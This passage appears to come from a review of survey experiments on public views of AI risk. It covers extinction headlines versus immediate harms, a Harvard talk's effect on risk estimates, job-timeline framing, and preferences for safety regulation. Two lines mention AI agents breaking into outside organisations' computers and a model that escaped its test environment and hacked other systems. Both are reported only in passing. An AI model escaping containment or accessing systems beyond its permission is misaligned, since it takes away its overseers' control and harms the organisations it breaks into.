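| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
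| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines slightly raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. After reading about extinction, participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

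The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2. Such an effect is plausible, because a biased hiring program may seem less serious when compared with human extinction. But the fall narrowly missed significance after adjustment, and it didn't recur in Study 3. Study 3's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect there probably lay between −0.2 and +0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, so a real effect in Britain remains possible. Among Americans, a few headlines about extinction don't seem to make present harms look much less serious.

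Ratings are a weak test of distraction, though, because a person can rate every harm highly and still think about only one. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for some rankings and invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

### What the headlines show about separateness

In the two studies that measured capability, the existential headlines raised ratings for immediate harms on the five-point scale by half to two-thirds as much as they raised ratings for existential harms. If people had a single attitude to both kinds of harm, the two ratings should have risen about equally, and if they had two unrelated attitudes, ratings for immediate harms should not have risen. The results fit two overlapping attitudes, as does Hoes and Gilardi's finding that the two kinds of risk load on different factors.

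However, it isn't clear that the two effects differ. In Study 3, only one was significant after adjustment, but that doesn't make the gap of 0.13 between them significant. The unadjusted p-value for immediate harms (0.02) implies a standard error of about 0.05. Assuming the other effect has the same standard error, the gap's margin of error is about 0.14 if people's two ratings are unrelated, or 0.10 if they correlate at 0.5. The article doesn't report this correlation, so the gap could still be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi could settle this by testing the gap directly.

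Another difficulty is that the control group read nothing, so part of the rise in concern about immediate harms may come simply from thinking about AI for a few minutes. A control group that read neutral news about AI would remove that explanation.

In their text, Hoes and Gilardi also report effects on existential risk only for capability, the measure they trusted least. A participant may have raised her capability rating because she learned from the headlines that serious people think AI could destroy humanity, without thinking it any more likely to happen.

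The experiments included a group that could show whether headlines about immediate harms raise concern about those harms without changing existential concern, but the article says little about how that group's ratings changed. Those results would help because, if only extinction headlines had a selective effect, the reason could be that most people have thought less about extinction and are easier to sway on it. The reverse of the distraction hypothesis is also possible, with warnings about biased software making people take extinction less seriously. A finding that extinction headlines don't distract from immediate harms doesn't test this.

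Combining job loss with bias and misinformation limits these results as much as it limits the factor analysis. If extinction headlines raised worry about jobs by 0.3 and lowered worry about bias by the same amount, the average of the two would show no effect. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't measure whether fear of extinction makes people want AI to slow down. Reading five headlines is brief exposure compared with months of news. The fieldwork also ended two years before AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers. Headlines might have larger effects now that people have seen the danger in the news, or smaller ones if most people have already changed their minds.

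### An hour of argument at Harvard

At a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

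In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that 89 of the about 180 people who attended answered the same questions before and after. The respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies developed AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

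| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' estimates moved most, which makes sense if the others had already heard the arguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two experts lowered their estimates. Participants also reported their familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion may have changed how much they thought they had known.

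The share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Most people already strongly agreed at the start, so few could move further. The audience was unusually likely to agree, even for Harvard. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey, as did 70% of voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute.

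The survey had no control group, but this matters less than usual because not much else could have changed people's minds within the hour. It's harder to tell whether their beliefs changed or only their answers. People who have just heard someone argue that the risk is high may feel they ought to report a high risk, even anonymously. Some who were unimpressed may also have left without taking the second survey. Soares, who gave the talk, helped to analyse its effect.

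The survey didn't ask about jobs or pace, so it can't show whether the talk raised concern about catastrophe alone. Adding a question about job losses before and after the talk would have made the survey a rough test of whether the two concerns move together.

### Telling people that change will come sooner

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried to change people's sense of how soon AI would threaten jobs. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and gave three randomly chosen groups different dates for when experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions: 2026, 2030 and 2060. A fourth group got no date.

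Only the group given the date 2060 was significantly more worried about job loss than the control group. If people minded the speed of job losses, we would expect the group given 2026 to worry most. Menon and Zhang suggest the distant date may have seemed more credible. When they combined the three groups, people who had read a forecast were somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than people who had not.

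According to the paper's abstract, which appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, although the university's article says at one point that they made people slightly more anxious. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Support for limits on automation was the experiment's closest measure of how fast people want AI to develop, and it was no higher in the three groups combined than in the control group.

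This is some evidence against the idea that people want AI to slow down because they think job losses are coming soon. It would be stronger if participants had believed the forecasts. In March 2024, many people probably doubted that AI would replace teachers and nurses within two years, and giving people a date they don't believe can't show how they would feel if they believed it. The experiment also varied when AI would arrive, not how quickly jobs would disappear afterward. A worker might be less alarmed by a change that starts next year and takes thirty years than by one that starts in thirty years and takes three.

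Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) also ran an experiment on AI's economic effects, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants knew little about AI and automation but were widely pessimistic about how these would affect jobs. The experiment recorded both their opinions and whether they signed petitions on Change.org. Signing a petition takes a little more effort than ticking a box, so petitions for and against a slowdown would be a useful addition to experiments on the pace of AI.

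Warnings about catastrophe seem able to change views on pace. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, frightening messages about existential risk had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, while hopeful ones increased support for regulation the most. The experiment doesn't show whether a warning about jobs would also affect support for a pause.

### Risk and unpredictability

In their seven-country study, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people separately whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to human society and how predictable its consequences were. People can think AI will do more good than harm and still feel that its consequences are unpredictable. If that feeling makes them cautious, it might be related to the dislike of rapid change that most polls don't measure.

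In the experiment, each respondent chose nine times between two proposed regulations. Each proposal randomly combined an aim (safety or innovation), a responsible party (governments or technology firms) and a scope (national or international). Overall, respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. This gap understates their preference for safety, because the two proposals had the same aim about 43% of the time. When the aims differed, respondents must have chosen safety about six times in ten.

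Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who scored AI as a risk with people who scored it as an opportunity, leaving out those at the midpoint. They made a separate comparison based on how unpredictable people thought AI was. Those who saw AI as a risk had a stronger preference for safety, as did those who saw it as unpredictable. Neither comparison is experimental, because the survey randomised the proposals and not the respondents' beliefs.

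Making the comparisons one at a time also leaves open whether unpredictability matters apart from risk. In an invented example, people who see AI as risky choose safety 65% of the time and everyone else 55%, whether or not they find AI unpredictable. If 80% of those who find AI unpredictable also see it as risky, compared with 40% of those who find it predictable, the first group will choose safety 63% of the time and the second 59%, even though unpredictability itself has no effect. Lundgren and Tallberg have the data to compare people who see the same amount of risk but differ on unpredictability.

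Each respondent made three choices about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The preference for safety was similar in all three areas, but people favoured governments over firms as rule-makers for policing and warfare and had no clear preference for the workplace. How AI is used seems to affect who people want to write the rules more than how cautious they want the rules to be.

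### Varying speed, jobs and catastrophe independently

Campaigners have less reason to keep the concerns apart. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. The polling firm recommends a story that starts with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, moves to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophes. This resembles the plan of Trippenbach and colleagues, who found in a message test that jobs and children were the most persuasive themes, but Engagious keeps catastrophe in the message.

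If the story works as Engagious reports, worry about jobs may make people more willing to listen to a warning about catastrophe rather than distract them from it. But a few focus groups can't establish this. The participants might have responded just as well to the part about hacking alone, or to the same story in reverse order. To find out, Engagious would have to randomly assign people to versions of the story that vary which parts they hear and in what order.

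No published experiment seems to independently vary the speed of AI development, the scale of job losses and the risk of catastrophe. A researcher could do so with eight versions of a short news story. Each version would say that AI will match human workers within either three years or thirty, forecast either heavy job losses or almost none, and report that experts expect either to lose control of AI or to keep it. All readers would then answer the same questions about jobs, catastrophe and pace.

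With 2,400 readers, researchers could estimate the effect of each change by comparing 1,200 of them with the other 1,200. If about half of the readers said AI was developing too fast, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points. Testing whether job losses matter more when AI arrives quickly would be harder, because it requires comparing four groups of 600, which doubles the margin to about 8 points.

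Readers may not separate speed, job losses and loss of control as carefully as the researcher does. Someone who reads that AI will match human workers within three years may conclude that nobody will have time to make it safe, even if the story says that experts expect to keep control. The researcher should therefore also ask how many jobs readers expect to disappear and how likely they think a loss of control is. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake fear of catastrophe for a dislike of speed.
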